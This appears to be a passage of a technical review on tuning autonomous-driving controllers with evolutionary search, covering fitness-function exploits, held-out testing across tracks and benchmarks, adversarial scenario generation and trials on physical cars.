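Evolutionary search can also exploit physical hardware. In a 2002 experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, a search for an electronic oscillator built from real components instead produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. The fitness function checked stability over only two milliseconds, and the received signal looked stable for that long.

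Exploits are especially troublesome in evolutionary search because the program breeds from the candidates that use them. Under Togelius and Lucas's selection scheme, a candidate that outscores the rest can double its number of descendants in each generation. If mutation doesn't disrupt the exploit, those descendants can fill a population of 100 in seven generations. Engineers who discover the exploit at the end may then have no drivers left that don't use it, and have to repeat the search.

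*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) addresses this problem in the evolution of computer programs. A second AI agent inspects the code of each candidate that passes the tests, and the search does not breed from any candidate the agent flags as an exploit. For a controller, the inspector would need to examine the recorded drive, because a list of gains shows little about how the car behaves.

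### Why the cases give no rate

Published anecdotes show that exploits happen, but not how often. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 accounts for being surprising, and nobody knows how many searches produced no exploit or one that went unnoticed. Togelius and Lucas say only that their position-based network exploited the fitness function "several times". The 16% that Sisask and colleagues report is a share of red-light violations, not of drives or trained drivers.

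Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, used automated detectors to count exploits in 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments. They found that the frequency of exploits depended significantly on how the designers had set up the reward. Their countermeasures reduced that frequency by up to 54.6% in controlled conditions but were harder to apply in practice. These figures come from reinforcement learning in games, simulated robots and custom tasks, so they don't measure how often evolved drivers exploit the score or the simulator. The detectors counted only the kinds of exploit they were built to find.

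To estimate how often evolutionary tuning produces exploits, a team would need to run many independent searches, define an exploit in advance, and review how every winner drives. If the team reviewed 20 winners and found no exploits, the 95% upper limit on the rate would still be about 14%.

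## Tests on tracks and traffic situations the search never saw

What engineers can conclude from a held-out test depends on how its scenarios differ from those in the tuning set.

### What a held-out test can change

| What changes | What a good result supports | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The score did not depend on one lucky sequence of random events | The controller may suit only this road |
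| Parameter values, such as grip or the car's mass | The controller tolerates a somewhat different car or road surface | Values outside the tested range |
| Road or city | The settings do not depend on particular bends or junctions | Situations that neither place contains |
| Kind of situation | The controller copes with some events missing from the tuning set | Other kinds of event |
| Simulator | The score did not depend on one program's physics or simulated drivers | Errors that both simulators share |

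A random seed can control either the simulator or the search. Testing a finished controller with new simulator seeds, which change the noise and starting positions, shows whether it can repeat its score. Rerunning the search with new search seeds shows whether it would find an equally good controller again.

Holding out a random sample of scenarios is the easiest method, but it gives a weak test when many scenarios are nearly identical. Suppose a team has 1,000 recorded clips, ten from each of 100 junctions, and holds out 200 at random. For each held-out clip, the tuning set will contain about seven others from the same junction, so a controller that relies on the layout of those junctions will do well on both sets. Holding out every clip from 20 junctions would also set aside 200 clips, but it would test the controller on junctions that were not used in tuning.

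Some cities are also harder to drive in than others. The planner in *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) scored more than 97% in Las Vegas but 92% in Pittsburgh on the same benchmark. A team that tuned a planner in Pittsburgh and tested it in Las Vegas could mistake easier driving for good generalisation.

In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on examples of good driving, without using evolution, in simulated streets and roundabouts in Parma. They then tested it on motorways and on streets in other parts of the map. It collided in 2.75% of drives in these unfamiliar places, compared with 3.75% in familiar ones. The researchers attribute the lower rate mainly to motorways having fewer complex interactions.

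The second figure does not match the 100 drives they describe, because 2.75% of 100 is not a whole number. Three collisions in 100 drives would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 8.5%, too wide to show which roads were safer.

### Evolved racing programs on new tracks

In *GP-RARS*, a 2011 manuscript, Shichel and Sipper used genetic programming to evolve drivers for the racing simulator RARS. In genetic programming, each candidate is a program instead of a list of numbers. Here each program consisted of two formulas, one for speed and one for steering. The formulas could use measurements such as the car's speed and its distance from the road edge ahead, and crossover swapped parts of the formulas between candidates.

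Every candidate drove on a copy of the Sepang circuit in Malaysia, which Shichel and Sipper chose for its variety of bends. Ten searches rewarded distance covered in a fixed time, and ten rewarded a short lap time. Shichel and Sipper kept the best driver from each group of ten searches.

On Sepang, the driver evolved for lap time averaged 159.8 s over 100 races, faster than a second evolved driver and 12 programs written by people. On 16 tracks that the search had not used, the two evolved drivers came second and third overall, but their results varied widely between tracks. The driver evolved for lap time was fastest on four tracks but came 10th on one and 11th on another. The other evolved driver was fastest on three tracks and came 13th on a track that the lap-time driver had won.

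Shichel and Sipper also evolved drivers on v01, a much simpler track. The table compares the best of them with the Sepang driver evolved for lap time.

| Test track | Driver evolved on v01 | Driver evolved on Sepang |
|---|---|---|
| v01 | 34.1 s | 35.0 s |
| clkwis | 71.7 s | 36.5 s |
| v03 | 90.0 s | 49.3 s |
| Sepang | did not finish | 159.8 s |

The v01 driver was 0.9 s faster on the track used in its search but took nearly twice as long on two others. On Sepang, it suffered too much damage to complete a lap. Each search used a single track, so the variety of bends on that track probably explains the difference.

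Tests on new tracks missed some weaknesses. The evolved drivers took a little damage on each lap, which did not matter in the single-lap races used for tuning, but in longer races they broke down after a few laps and never finished. In three-lap races against other cars, they came first and fourth, although they had no information about where the other cars were. Shichel and Sipper suggest that a "brutal drive-through strategy" was good enough, which on a public road would mean hitting other vehicles.

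Evolved paths transfer much worse than these drivers. Shichel and Sipper remark that using a genetic algorithm to find the best path is highly effective on a known track without random effects but performs very poorly on unknown tracks. They are describing other researchers' work and give no figures. RARS competitions separated planning drivers, which could study the track before the race, from reactive drivers, which could not.

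### One setting for six tracks

Kim, Na and Kim (2012), in *Optimization of an Autonomous Car Controller using a Self-Adaptive Evolutionary Strategy*, looked for settings that would work on many tracks in TORCS. They added new speed and steering rules to an existing controller, BFB3, and evolved the rules' ten settings separately on each of six tracks. They then tested the best settings from each track on the other five.

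To find the most general setting, they took 300 candidates from different stages of the six searches and drove each on all six tracks. They chose the candidate that lost the least time in total compared with each track's own winner. The table gives lap times in seconds.

| Track | BFB3 | Tuned on this track | Tuned on one of the other five | Most general setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine1 | 162.63 | 158.49 | 161.27 to 162.27 | 160.49 |
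| ASpeedWay | 36.67 | 35.27 | 36.35 to 37.77 | 37.25 |
| CgTrack2 | 65.92 | 64.05 | 64.58 to 65.44 | 65.15 |
| ERoad | 88.25 | 79.54 | 80.62 to 86.40 | 78.33 |
| Wheel1 | 93.34 | 90.17 | 91.93 to 118.99 | 90.69 |
| Wheel2 | 139.97 | 133.03 | 133.37 to 135.51 | 134.91 |

In 29 of the 30 transfers to another track, the lap took less than 9% longer than with that track's own settings. The exception was the transfer of the best CgTrack2 settings to Wheel1, where the lap took 29 s longer. Those settings were the fastest of the five transferred to ASpeedWay, so a team that had tested them only there would have missed the problem.

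The most general setting beat BFB3 on five of the six tracks. Kim and colleagues write that it was always better, but in their own figures it was slower on ASpeedWay.

Most of the advantage disappeared on 12 further tracks. The most general setting was fastest on one track, the second most general on three and BFB3 on four. Lap times were nearly equal on the other four. Kim and colleagues had used all six original tracks to choose the general setting, so only the 12 new tracks tested generalisation. They expect that tuning on more tracks would help.

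BFB3 uses a neural network to estimate the risk of getting stuck at an approaching corner and slows down accordingly. The search also removed this source of caution, because one value in the most general setting reduces the estimate to zero. Kim and colleagues had found the network too cautious, so ignoring it may have been sensible on these tracks. They did not test whether ignoring it explains why BFB3 was faster on some of the others.

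### Context-and-skill networks in CARLA

In *Generalization of Agent Behavior through Explicit Representation of Context*, Tutum, Abdulquddos and Miikkulainen (2020) tested evolved drivers well outside the conditions of the search. Their driver has a skill network that responds to the present situation and a context network with a memory of how the car has been responding. A third network combines their outputs to control the steering and throttle. They compared this driver with versions that lacked either the context network or the skill network.

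| | During the search | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the car's steering and torque response | Up to 15% either way | Up to 35% either way |
| Combination | One changed at a time | Both changed together |
| Track | Training track | New track with sharper bends |
| Drives | 12 per candidate in each generation | 1,225 per driver |

Only about 18% of the test drives kept both changes within 15%, and most of those still used combinations that had not occurred in the search.

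The full driver was better at reaching its destination than either reduced version. It stayed much closer to the lane centre than the driver without context, but did about as well as the driver without the skill network, or slightly worse. It steered much more steadily than the driver without the skill network and about as steadily as the driver without context.

Tutum and colleagues present these results as differences between drivers, so the results do not show whether any driver was safe. Their safety measure covered lane position and steering but not collisions. The test also changed the track and the car's responses together, so it is impossible to tell which change caused more difficulty.

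Because CARLA simulations were slow, the researchers ran the search only once for each version, compared with five or six times in two simpler games. The 1,225 test drives compare three particular drivers in detail, but another search could have produced a worse full driver or a better reduced one.

The safety measure also had an obvious loophole. It added up the car's distance from the lane centre and its changes in steering, and lower was better, so a car that started in the centre of its lane and never moved would have had a perfect score. The search treated the remaining distance to the destination as a separate objective, but a stationary car could still be Pareto-optimal because no other car would be safer. Tutum and colleagues therefore ended the search only when a driver met a safety target and came within 55 m of its destination.

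They also evolved a larger driver without context that had as many parameters as the full driver. It did worse than the smaller version in the generalisation tests, apparently because it overfitted more easily, so they excluded it from the comparison. The test results therefore influenced which drivers they compared.

### The PDM planner on nuPlan and interPlan

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, introduced PDM-Closed, a road-traffic planner tuned by hand. It extends the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule for following the car ahead. They tested it on nuPlan, a benchmark that uses 1,300 hours of recorded driving.

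At each step, PDM-Closed combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates the resulting 15 plans and follows the one with the highest score. It cannot change lanes. Dauner and colleagues set the IDM parameters by hand and used five target speeds because no single one worked well everywhere.

nuPlan gives each 15-second scenario a score from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort, speed and time to collision. A collision that the car causes usually reduces the score to zero. The other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react according to IDM.

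On Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 93 with replayed traffic and 92 with reactive traffic. An early version of the planner with an added learned component won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, scoring 93 in both modes on the official leaderboard. The leaderboard result is good evidence against overfitting to Val14. But the leaderboard and Val14 used the same simulator and similar situations, and Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not specifically test unseen towns or new kinds of scenario.

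PDM-Closed also had an advantage on this benchmark, because it scores its plans much as nuPlan does and simulates them with the same controller and car model. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, warns that IDM planners may benefit unfairly from simulated traffic that follows IDM. The human drivers' recorded paths scored only 80 with reactive traffic, so a planner that beats that score is not necessarily safer than a person.

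Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, altered nuPlan scenarios to create rarer situations. Their benchmark, interPlan, contains eight kinds of scenario, with ten examples of each. PDM-Closed scored highest of the eight existing planners they tested, with only 42.

| Scenarios | PDM-Closed | IDM |
|---|---|---|
| Val14, for comparison | 92 | 77 |
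| Steering around a parked vehicle | 74 | 0 |
| Lane changes (three traffic densities) | 62 | 61 |
| Jaywalking pedestrians | 48 | 66 |
| Construction zone | 18 | 0 |
| Overtaking a parked vehicle in the oncoming lane | 9 | 0 |
| Accident site | 0 | 0 |
| interPlan overall | 42 | 31 |

A car can score low on interPlan without crashing. A car that gets stuck scores zero, and PDM-Closed sometimes stopped behind an obstacle. In the 30 lane-change scenarios, it had no collisions but never reached the correct lane. interPlan adds lane changes and passing obstacles to nuPlan's scoring rule, so the scores of 92 and 42 are not on exactly the same scale.

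The result with pedestrians is more worrying for safety, because PDM-Closed did worse than the simpler IDM. Hallgarten and colleagues attribute this to PDM-Closed looking only 2 s ahead when comparing speeds, although Dauner's team describes 4 s simulations, with 2 s as the threshold for emergency braking. In two scenarios, a collision was unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within those 2 s. In another, the car swerved around pedestrians at high speed instead of stopping. PDM-Closed scored 15 points higher than IDM on Val14, so anyone choosing between them by that score would have picked PDM-Closed.

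Hallgarten and colleagues also looked for difficult cases within Val14. PDM-Closed scored below 60 in 51 scenarios, but the simulation was at fault in 28 of them. The car began off the road or too close to an obstacle, an object suddenly appeared, or a simulated driver did something unrealistic, such as running a red light. A search for the last few points on Val14 would therefore partly adapt to faults in the simulation.

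### Planners from 2025 and 2026

Newer planners have slightly improved on PDM-Closed's nuPlan scores. *CaRL* (2025) describes a network trained by reinforcement learning that scored 93.87 with replayed traffic and 93.12 with reactive traffic. These scores leave little room for improvement, so tests that change something else are more informative.

*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the reactive IDM traffic with more realistic simulated drivers. The rule-based planners and a planner that combined learning with rules scored lower in the new traffic, so part of their earlier scores may have come from the simplified traffic. *CarPLAN* (2026) tested a trained planner on both nuPlan and a second simulator, Waymax.

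*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) comes closer to evolutionary tuning, but it uses random search. It tunes the cost weights and clearance margins of several planners on 84 nuPlan training scenarios, then tests them on Val14 and the harder Test14-hard. It also tunes planners on the nuScenes dataset and uses those settings unchanged on the HUGSIM benchmark. For comparison, it lists PDM-Closed's scores on Test14-hard as 65.1 with replayed traffic and 75.2 with reactive traffic.

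*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) presents two planners that address PDM-Closed's failures. RAD is a rule-based planner that can change lanes and looks for new routes at every step. When the road is blocked, it reduces the penalties for leaving the drivable area or driving in the wrong direction. LAD is a language model trained to plan driving. RAD had the best results of any rule-based planner on Test14-hard and interPlan, and LAD had the best of any learned planner.

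Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many supposedly hard scenarios require only better lane changing. But RAD's designers knew how PDM-Closed had failed on interPlan, whereas Dauner and colleagues designed PDM-Closed before interPlan existed. RAD's score is therefore good evidence that it can handle the situations in interPlan, but weaker evidence of how it would handle situations its designers did not anticipate.

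How a team selects hard scenarios can also bias a comparison. *VLMPlanner* (2025) built its sets of hard scenarios using PDM's results on 100 scenarios of each of 14 types. PDM will look worse on scenarios chosen because it fails them than on scenarios chosen without reference to any planner.

These results show that a planner's average score on ordinary traffic is a poor predictor of its performance in rarer situations. They don't show how well evolved controllers generalise, because none of the planners compared here came from an evolutionary search.

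### A protocol for testing an evolved controller

Before the search begins, the team should divide its scenarios into a tuning set, a development set for decisions such as when to stop the search, and a final test set. All scenarios from one junction belong in the same set. The final set should include a city and some kinds of situation that the other two sets lack. It should also include familiar situations in new places and new situations in familiar cities, so that the team can tell whether the place or the situation caused a poor result.

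Scenarios that a search uses to choose winners are a tuning set, whatever they are called. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) evolves strategies for training driving networks and calculates each strategy's fitness on 50 "held-out" scenarios. Even if the networks never train on these scenarios, the search selects strategies by their results on them, so a fair test of the winning strategy needs other scenarios.

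Someone outside the tuning team should keep the final test set hidden from the team and run the test. Before seeing any results, the team should write down which controller it will submit, what counts as failure and how much progress the car must make.

The team should also repeat the whole search with several random seeds, perhaps ten. Shichel and Sipper ran ten searches for each fitness function but analysed only the best driver from each group, so their results do not show what a typical search would produce. The team should use the development set to choose its controller from the ten searches' winners. It can then run the other nine on the final set to show how much they vary, but choosing the best of the ten on that set would bring back selection bias.

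The report should give the number of collisions and an interval for the collision rate alongside the average score. In this invented example, a collision reduces a scenario's score to zero, as it usually does in nuPlan.

| Controller | Average score | Collisions in 500 scenarios | 95% interval for the collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93 | 10 | 1.0% to 3.6% |
| B | 92 | 2 | 0.05% to 1.4% |

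Controller A has five times as many collisions but the higher average score. Its eight extra collisions lower its average by only about 1.5 points, and its slightly better scores in the other scenarios more than make up for this.

These intervals assume the scenarios are independent. If several come from the same junction, the team can estimate the interval by repeatedly drawing whole junctions at random, with replacement, and recalculating the collision rate. *World-Model-Guided Plan Search for Cooperative Mixed-Traffic Control at Bottlenecks* (2026) uses similar resampling within an evolutionary search for traffic-control plans and keeps starting states from the same traffic scenario together. Resampling does not work when there are no collisions, because every sample then has a rate of zero. In that case, the team can apply the rule of three to the number of junctions.

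The team should record every use of the final set, including tests of versions it later discards. If anyone changes the controller in response to the results, the next version needs a fresh final set.

No single team can keep a complete record of this kind for a public benchmark. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) adds a fixed set of difficult scenarios to interPlan and reports results on them separately from the official scores. A fixed set makes later results comparable, but other teams can still design their planners around it.

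## Searching for the scenarios that make a controller fail

Engineers can also use evolutionary search to find scenarios that make a controller fail. They keep the controller fixed and evolve the scenarios, using a fitness function that rewards near misses and collisions. The resulting adversarial scenarios can expose weaknesses that the tuning set missed. Engineers can then add these scenarios to the set and tune the controller again.

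*Evolutionary Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Müller, 2018) used a genetic algorithm to evolve road networks that made it hard for a simulated car to stay in its lane. Other searches keep the road fixed and evolve the movements of the surrounding vehicles.

### Scoring a near miss

A simple fitness function uses the time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The search looks for scenarios that minimise the lowest time to collision during the drive. Counting collisions instead would not guide the search until it found the first one, because every scenario before that would score zero.

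In this invented example, the tested car is travelling at 15 m/s when another car cuts in at a steady 10 m/s. The tested car reacts after 1 s, then brakes at 8 m/s².

| Gap when the other car cuts in | Lowest time to collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 1.4 s | no collision |
| 9 m | 0.8 s | no collision |
| 6 m | 0 s | collision at 3 m/s |

The search would breed from the 9 m scenario rather than the 12 m one, and soon reach the collision at 6 m. But that collision would reveal little about the controller, because any car with this reaction time and braking would need a gap of at least 6.6 m to avoid a collision without steering. Engineers looking for avoidable crashes could therefore reject smaller gaps, or keep them only if the car had room to swerve.

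The other vehicles need limits too. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, warn that aggressive searches for collisions can produce a car that spins on the spot or makes a physically impossible turn to hit the tested car. Limits on acceleration and steering rule out such movements but still allow a car to ram the tested car deliberately. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm to find scenarios with many conflicts, then mutates the scenario with the most conflicts to turn them into collisions. The method records a collision if the tested car caused it.

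Time to collision also misses some dangers. If two cars drive 1 m apart at the same speed, the gap between them is not shrinking, so their time to collision is infinite. *PAFOT* (2024), another genetic search for test scenarios, includes both time to collision and the smallest distance between the vehicles in its fitness function.

### STRIVE: retuning a planner on hard scenarios

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, which uses a neural network trained on real traffic to keep the other vehicles' motion plausible. STRIVE starts with eight seconds of recorded driving and leaves the first two unchanged. For the remaining six, the network turns a short list of numbers for each vehicle into a path and estimates how likely those numbers are.

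STRIVE adjusts the numbers for all the other vehicles together so that one of them hits the tested car while the traffic as a whole remains likely. It relaxes the likelihood requirement for the vehicle closest to a collision, because the network learned from recordings without collisions. STRIVE makes these adjustments using gradients rather than evolution.

A second optimisation then searches for a path that would have avoided the crash. It found one for 86.8% of the collisions with a rule-based planner, and STRIVE discards the rest. The search uses the other vehicles' future movements, so a driver without that information might not have found the same path.

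The rule-based planner follows the lanes and chooses the path that covers the most distance while keeping the estimated chance of a collision below a limit. Rempe and colleagues retuned it by testing 432 combinations of settings, including the collision limit, top speed and maximum acceleration. Like an evolutionary search, this grid sweep selected the winner by its score on the tuning set, which here was the collision rate.

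They first tuned the planner on 800 ordinary eight-second scenarios, then on a mixture of ordinary and hard ones. In a third version, the planner had separate settings for dangerous situations, and a neural network controlled when it used them. The table gives the results on held-out scenarios.

| Tuning | Collisions, ordinary scenarios | Collisions, hard scenarios | Average impact speed, hard scenarios |
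|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenarios only | 4.6% | 68.6% | 10.5 m/s |
| Ordinary and hard scenarios | 6.0% | 51.4% | 13.9 m/s |
| Separate settings for danger | 4.6% | 54.3% | 10.9 m/s |

The 4.6% collision rate on the ordinary scenarios was close to the best attainable rate of 3.2%, which would have required choosing the best settings for each scenario separately. Some collisions were unavoidable because the recorded traffic did not react to the car, or because the car started away from the lanes the planner follows.

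Mixed tuning reduced the collision rate by 17.2 percentage points in hard scenarios but raised it by 1.4 points in ordinary ones. By these figures, it would reduce the overall rate only if scenarios like the hard ones made up more than about 7.5% of driving. The remaining collisions in hard scenarios happened at higher speeds. Multiplying the collision rate by the square of the average impact speed, a rough guide to crash energy, gives a total about 30% higher than before the mixed tuning.

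Separate settings avoided most of this trade-off. But the percentages for hard scenarios match 24, 18 and 19 collisions out of 35 scenarios. If there were only 35, mixed tuning and separate settings differed by one collision.

The comparison also puts the original tuning at a disadvantage, because Rempe and colleagues generated the hard scenarios by attacking the planner under its default settings and under the settings tuned on ordinary driving. Retuning would probably look less successful after a new search against the retuned planner, but they do not report one.

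Tuning could not fix some failures because the planner could not change lanes. All the settings failed in most of the head-on scenarios used for tuning. Rempe and colleagues excluded from the held-out results any scenario where every setting failed, so the 51.4% covers only crashes that at least one of the 432 combinations could avoid.

### Different generators lead to different settings

In *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction*, Chen, Kung and colleagues (2025) tuned PDM, the road-traffic planner from the previous section, on scenarios from two generators. One was C-STRIVE, a version of STRIVE's traffic model that takes the desired collision type as input. The other was their own, which first predicts how the two vehicles will be positioned at impact, then calculates a path that brings the attacking vehicle there on time.

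C-STRIVE's attackers were often too aggressive and hit the car earlier than intended. Chen and colleagues report that tuning on these scenarios made PDM favour more frequent lane changes. PDM normally stays in its lane, but their version could shift its path sideways to evade another vehicle. The lane changes helped with oncoming cars and rear-end collisions, which the planner could avoid only by moving sideways.

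They used a grid search for this tuning too. The table gives the planner's collision rates.

| Type of collision | Default settings | Tuned on C-STRIVE | Tuned on Chen and colleagues' generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 8.1% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Oncoming car | 43.4% | 39.4% | 40.0% |
| Rear-end | 72.6% | 70.3% | 70.4% |
| Crossing at a junction | 14.9% | 12.9% | 12.5% |
| Left turn across traffic | 27.8% | 20.9% | 20.8% |

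Both tunings reduced four kinds of collision and slightly increased the fifth. The choice of generator changed the planner's behaviour, but collision rates differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between the two tunings. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they tested on different scenarios from those used for tuning, so the table is weak evidence of how well either tuning generalises.

The choice of generator had a larger effect on comparisons between planners. On C-STRIVE's scenarios, the two planners looked about equally safe, with untuned PDM colliding in 24% of cases and STRIVE's rule-based planner in 25%. On the other generator's scenarios, PDM collided in 39% of cases and the rule-based planner in 30%.

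Nie and colleagues tested whether the benefit of training with one scenario generator carries over to another. They trained driving networks by reinforcement learning, then tested them on held-out scenarios from two generators. One, CAT (closed-loop adversarial training), generates attacks with a learned model of vehicle motion, and the other uses fixed rules.

| Training scenarios | Collisions in CAT scenarios | Collisions in rule-based scenarios |
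|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 45.4% | 46.1% |
| CAT | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| Rule-based attacks | 34.8% | 29.3% |
| Nie and colleagues' generator | 30.7% | 33.4% |

Networks trained on either kind of attack did best on that kind, but they also did better on the other kind than networks trained only on recorded traffic. Testing on only one generator would still have been misleading, because the network trained on CAT collided about 9 percentage points more often when the attacks came from fixed rules instead of CAT.

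### Evolving the scenarios a driver trains on

*Lamarck's Driving School* evolves the mix of scenarios used to train a driving network. It scores each mix by how well the trained network drives, whereas an adversarial search favours scenarios that cause crashes. A mix full of unavoidable collisions would probably score poorly, because the network would learn little from them.

Each candidate consists of a driving network and a description of the mix of scenarios it trains on, including their traffic density, initial speeds and shortest times to collision. In each generation, ten candidates train for 25,000 steps, each on its own mix. They then compete on the same 50 Waymo and 50 nuScenes scenarios. The score rewards completed drives and penalises collisions and leaving the road.

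The next generation consists of four copies, three candidates produced by crossover and three by mutation. Crossover and mutation change only the training mix. Each new candidate inherits its parent's trained network, so driving skill accumulates over the generations. This kind of inheritance is called Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the naturalist who thought that animals pass on characteristics acquired during their lives.

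After 12 generations, the researchers averaged the best mixes into a fixed training programme with six stages. The programme takes 300,000 training steps, compared with 3 million for the full search. They tested the resulting drivers on 100 Waymo and 83 nuScenes scenarios that the search had not used.

| Training method | Overall score | Waymo: completed | Waymo: collisions | nuScenes: completed | nuScenes: collisions |
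|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 78.6 | 79.6% | 18.2% | 65.5% | 22.2% |
| Easy to difficult | 79.8 | 81.0% | 15.2% | 66.5% | 22.9% |
| CAT | 80.1 | 81.6% | 16.2% | 66.5% | 20.0% |
| Fixed six-stage programme | 82.7 | 85.4% | 13.2% | 69.2% | 21.9% |
| Best evolved driver | 84.0 | 82.0% | 16.0% | 78.3% | 13.3% |

The first four rows are averages of five training runs, but the evolved driver comes from a single search. Its 13.3% collision rate on nuScenes is 11 collisions in 83 scenarios. The 95% interval is about 7% to 22%, which includes CAT's average, so the evolved driver's apparent advantage over CAT could be partly luck.

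The score also gives completed drives 2.4 times as much weight as collisions, so the evolved driver could score highest even though it collided more often on Waymo than the driver trained on progressively harder scenarios. The fixed programme likewise scored higher than CAT but had slightly more collisions on nuScenes.

In another test, the researchers replaced the evolved mixes with random ones, and the score fell from 84.0 to 71.8. It fell to 67.9 when each network restarted from scratch in every generation. The second drop is hard to interpret because restarting limited each network to 25,000 training steps. Each comparison also used only one random seed.

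### When drivers and scenarios evolve against each other

Competitive co-evolution evolves a population of drivers against a population of scenarios. Drivers gain fitness by handling the current scenarios, and scenarios gain fitness by making the current drivers fail. Ideally, each population keeps forcing the other to improve, but this process can fail in several ways.

The populations may cycle without improving. Suppose some drivers brake hard when an obstacle appears, which avoids it but gets them hit from behind if a car is following closely. Others brake gently and avoid the rear-end collision, but hit the obstacle. If most drivers brake hard, scenarios with close followers become more common. Gentle drivers then do better and spread, which favours scenarios with sudden obstacles, and hard braking returns. Drivers in every generation adapt to the scenarios they meet, yet after 100 generations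 they may be no safer than at the start. A driver that slows down early could handle both dangers, but it has a clear advantage only if the tuning set contains both at once.

Controllers can also forget how to handle scenarios that have disappeared from the search. *MindDrive* (2025) describes a similar loss in reinforcement learning without co-evolution. Additional training reduced a model's driving score from 78.04 to 73.69, which the paper attributes to forgetting. Engineers can keep an archive of old scenarios and test every new generation on it, but these tests take longer as the archive grows.

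In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) train a driving policy by reinforcement learning while a generator produces new attacks. Their archive holds at most five adversarial versions of each recorded scene, and when a sixth arrives, they delete the oldest. The original scenes always remain, but if the policy lost the ability to handle a deleted version, training would no longer reveal it.

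Rewarding scenarios for causing collisions also favours impossible ones. A scenario in which every driver crashes has the highest possible fitness but does not distinguish good drivers from bad ones. If only an extremely slow driver survives, the search may select for excessive caution. Nie and colleagues' networks trained on rule-based attacks show the drawbacks of such caution. In another set of adversarial scenarios, they had fewer collisions than networks trained on recorded traffic (33% compared with 44%), but they drove about a third more slowly and completed less of their routes.

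Mei and colleagues define a scenario as solvable if at least one possible driver could get through it safely. They used a rule-based expert to judge this and trained their generator to prefer scenarios the expert could handle. The number of unsolvable scenarios fell from 606, about 4% of the total, to 20. The average minimum time to collision stayed at about 0.58 s, so the scenarios were still dangerous by that measure. However, the expert's failure does not prove that a crash was unavoidable, so this method may also remove some difficult but useful scenarios.

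Excluding impossible scenarios is especially important for their training method, which selects scenarios in proportion to the driver's predicted chance of failure. The driver would always fail an impossible scenario, so with an accurate predictor, the method would keep selecting it however much the driver improved.

### Does adversarial tuning close the gaps?

Adversarial search can find a danger missing from the data much faster than recording more traffic would. In the earlier braking example, a search that could vary the leader's braking up to 8 m/s² would soon show that a 5 m gap was unsafe. But if the search allowed braking only up to 6 m/s², tuning would give a gap of about 12 m, and the car would still hit a leader braking at 8 m/s².

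STRIVE has similar limits. It moves only cars and trucks, so it could not have found PDM's trouble with jaywalking pedestrians. It also leaves the map unchanged and assumes that the tested car perceives its surroundings perfectly. Its traffic model can make rare behaviour harder to find, because it penalises movements that were unlikely in the recordings. Relaxing the penalty would allow more unusual behaviour, but also more behaviour that no real driver would show.

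Engineers can reduce this dependence by tuning with one generator and testing with another, and by searching again after every change to the controller. They also need a separate set of ordinary scenarios, because STRIVE's mixed tuning made ordinary driving worse. None of these measures covers a danger that all the generators leave out.

A controller's failure rate on scenarios found by search is not its failure rate on the road. With the same settings, STRIVE's planner collided in 1.2% of a set of recorded scenes and in 27.4% of them after STRIVE altered only the traffic.

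A team can use deliberately dangerous tests to estimate how often a controller will fail on the road if it knows how common each kind of situation is. Suppose close cut-ins make up 1% of real cut-ins but half of a test set, and the controller fails in 20% of the close cut-ins. They contribute 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate for real cut-ins. This works only if the team draws its close cut-ins at random from realistic close cut-ins. An adversarial search looks for the worst cases, so the proportion that end in a collision depends partly on how long the search runs.

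A search that finds no collisions does not give a collision rate either. The rule of three does not apply, because an evolutionary search chooses each generation of scenarios using the results of the last. The search may have missed a failure because it stopped too early or because the fitness function favoured other scenarios.

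## Trials on physical cars

A trial on a physical car can reveal errors that every simulator shares, such as incorrect tyre grip or an omitted steering delay. Most published trials of evolved settings have used closed courses, and several used model cars.

### A Citroën C3 with evolved steering rules

In *Automatic lateral control for unmanned vehicles via genetic algorithms*, Onieva, Naranjo and colleagues evolved a fuzzy steering controller for a Citroën C3. The controller receives the car's distance from a reference line and the angle between that line and the car's direction of travel. It returns a steering-wheel position between −1 (full right) and 1 (full left), and a motor turns the wheel to that position.

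Two people first drove the car along a route with three left-hand curves followed by three right-hand ones. The researchers averaged the drivers' traces onto a grid covering distances of up to 5 m and angles of up to 180° on either side. Neither driver had been in an extreme position, so parts of the grid stayed empty, and the researchers added two cases by hand. A car positioned and turned as far to the right as possible had to steer fully left, and a car in the mirror-image position had to steer fully right. They added no case for a car that is far off the line but already heading back towards it, so the controller's response there depended on how its rules extended the recorded data.

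The search minimised

F = 0.75 × MSE + 0.25 × D

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the controller's steering and the drivers' steering, and D is the largest change in steering between neighbouring grid points. A small D prevents sudden jerks of the wheel. Onieva and colleagues chose the weights to make imitation count for more than smoothness, but the weights alone do not guarantee this. Suppose the controller's steering typically differs from the drivers' by 0.1 and the largest step is also 0.1. The imitation term is then 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0075 and the smoothness term is 0.025, more than three times as large.

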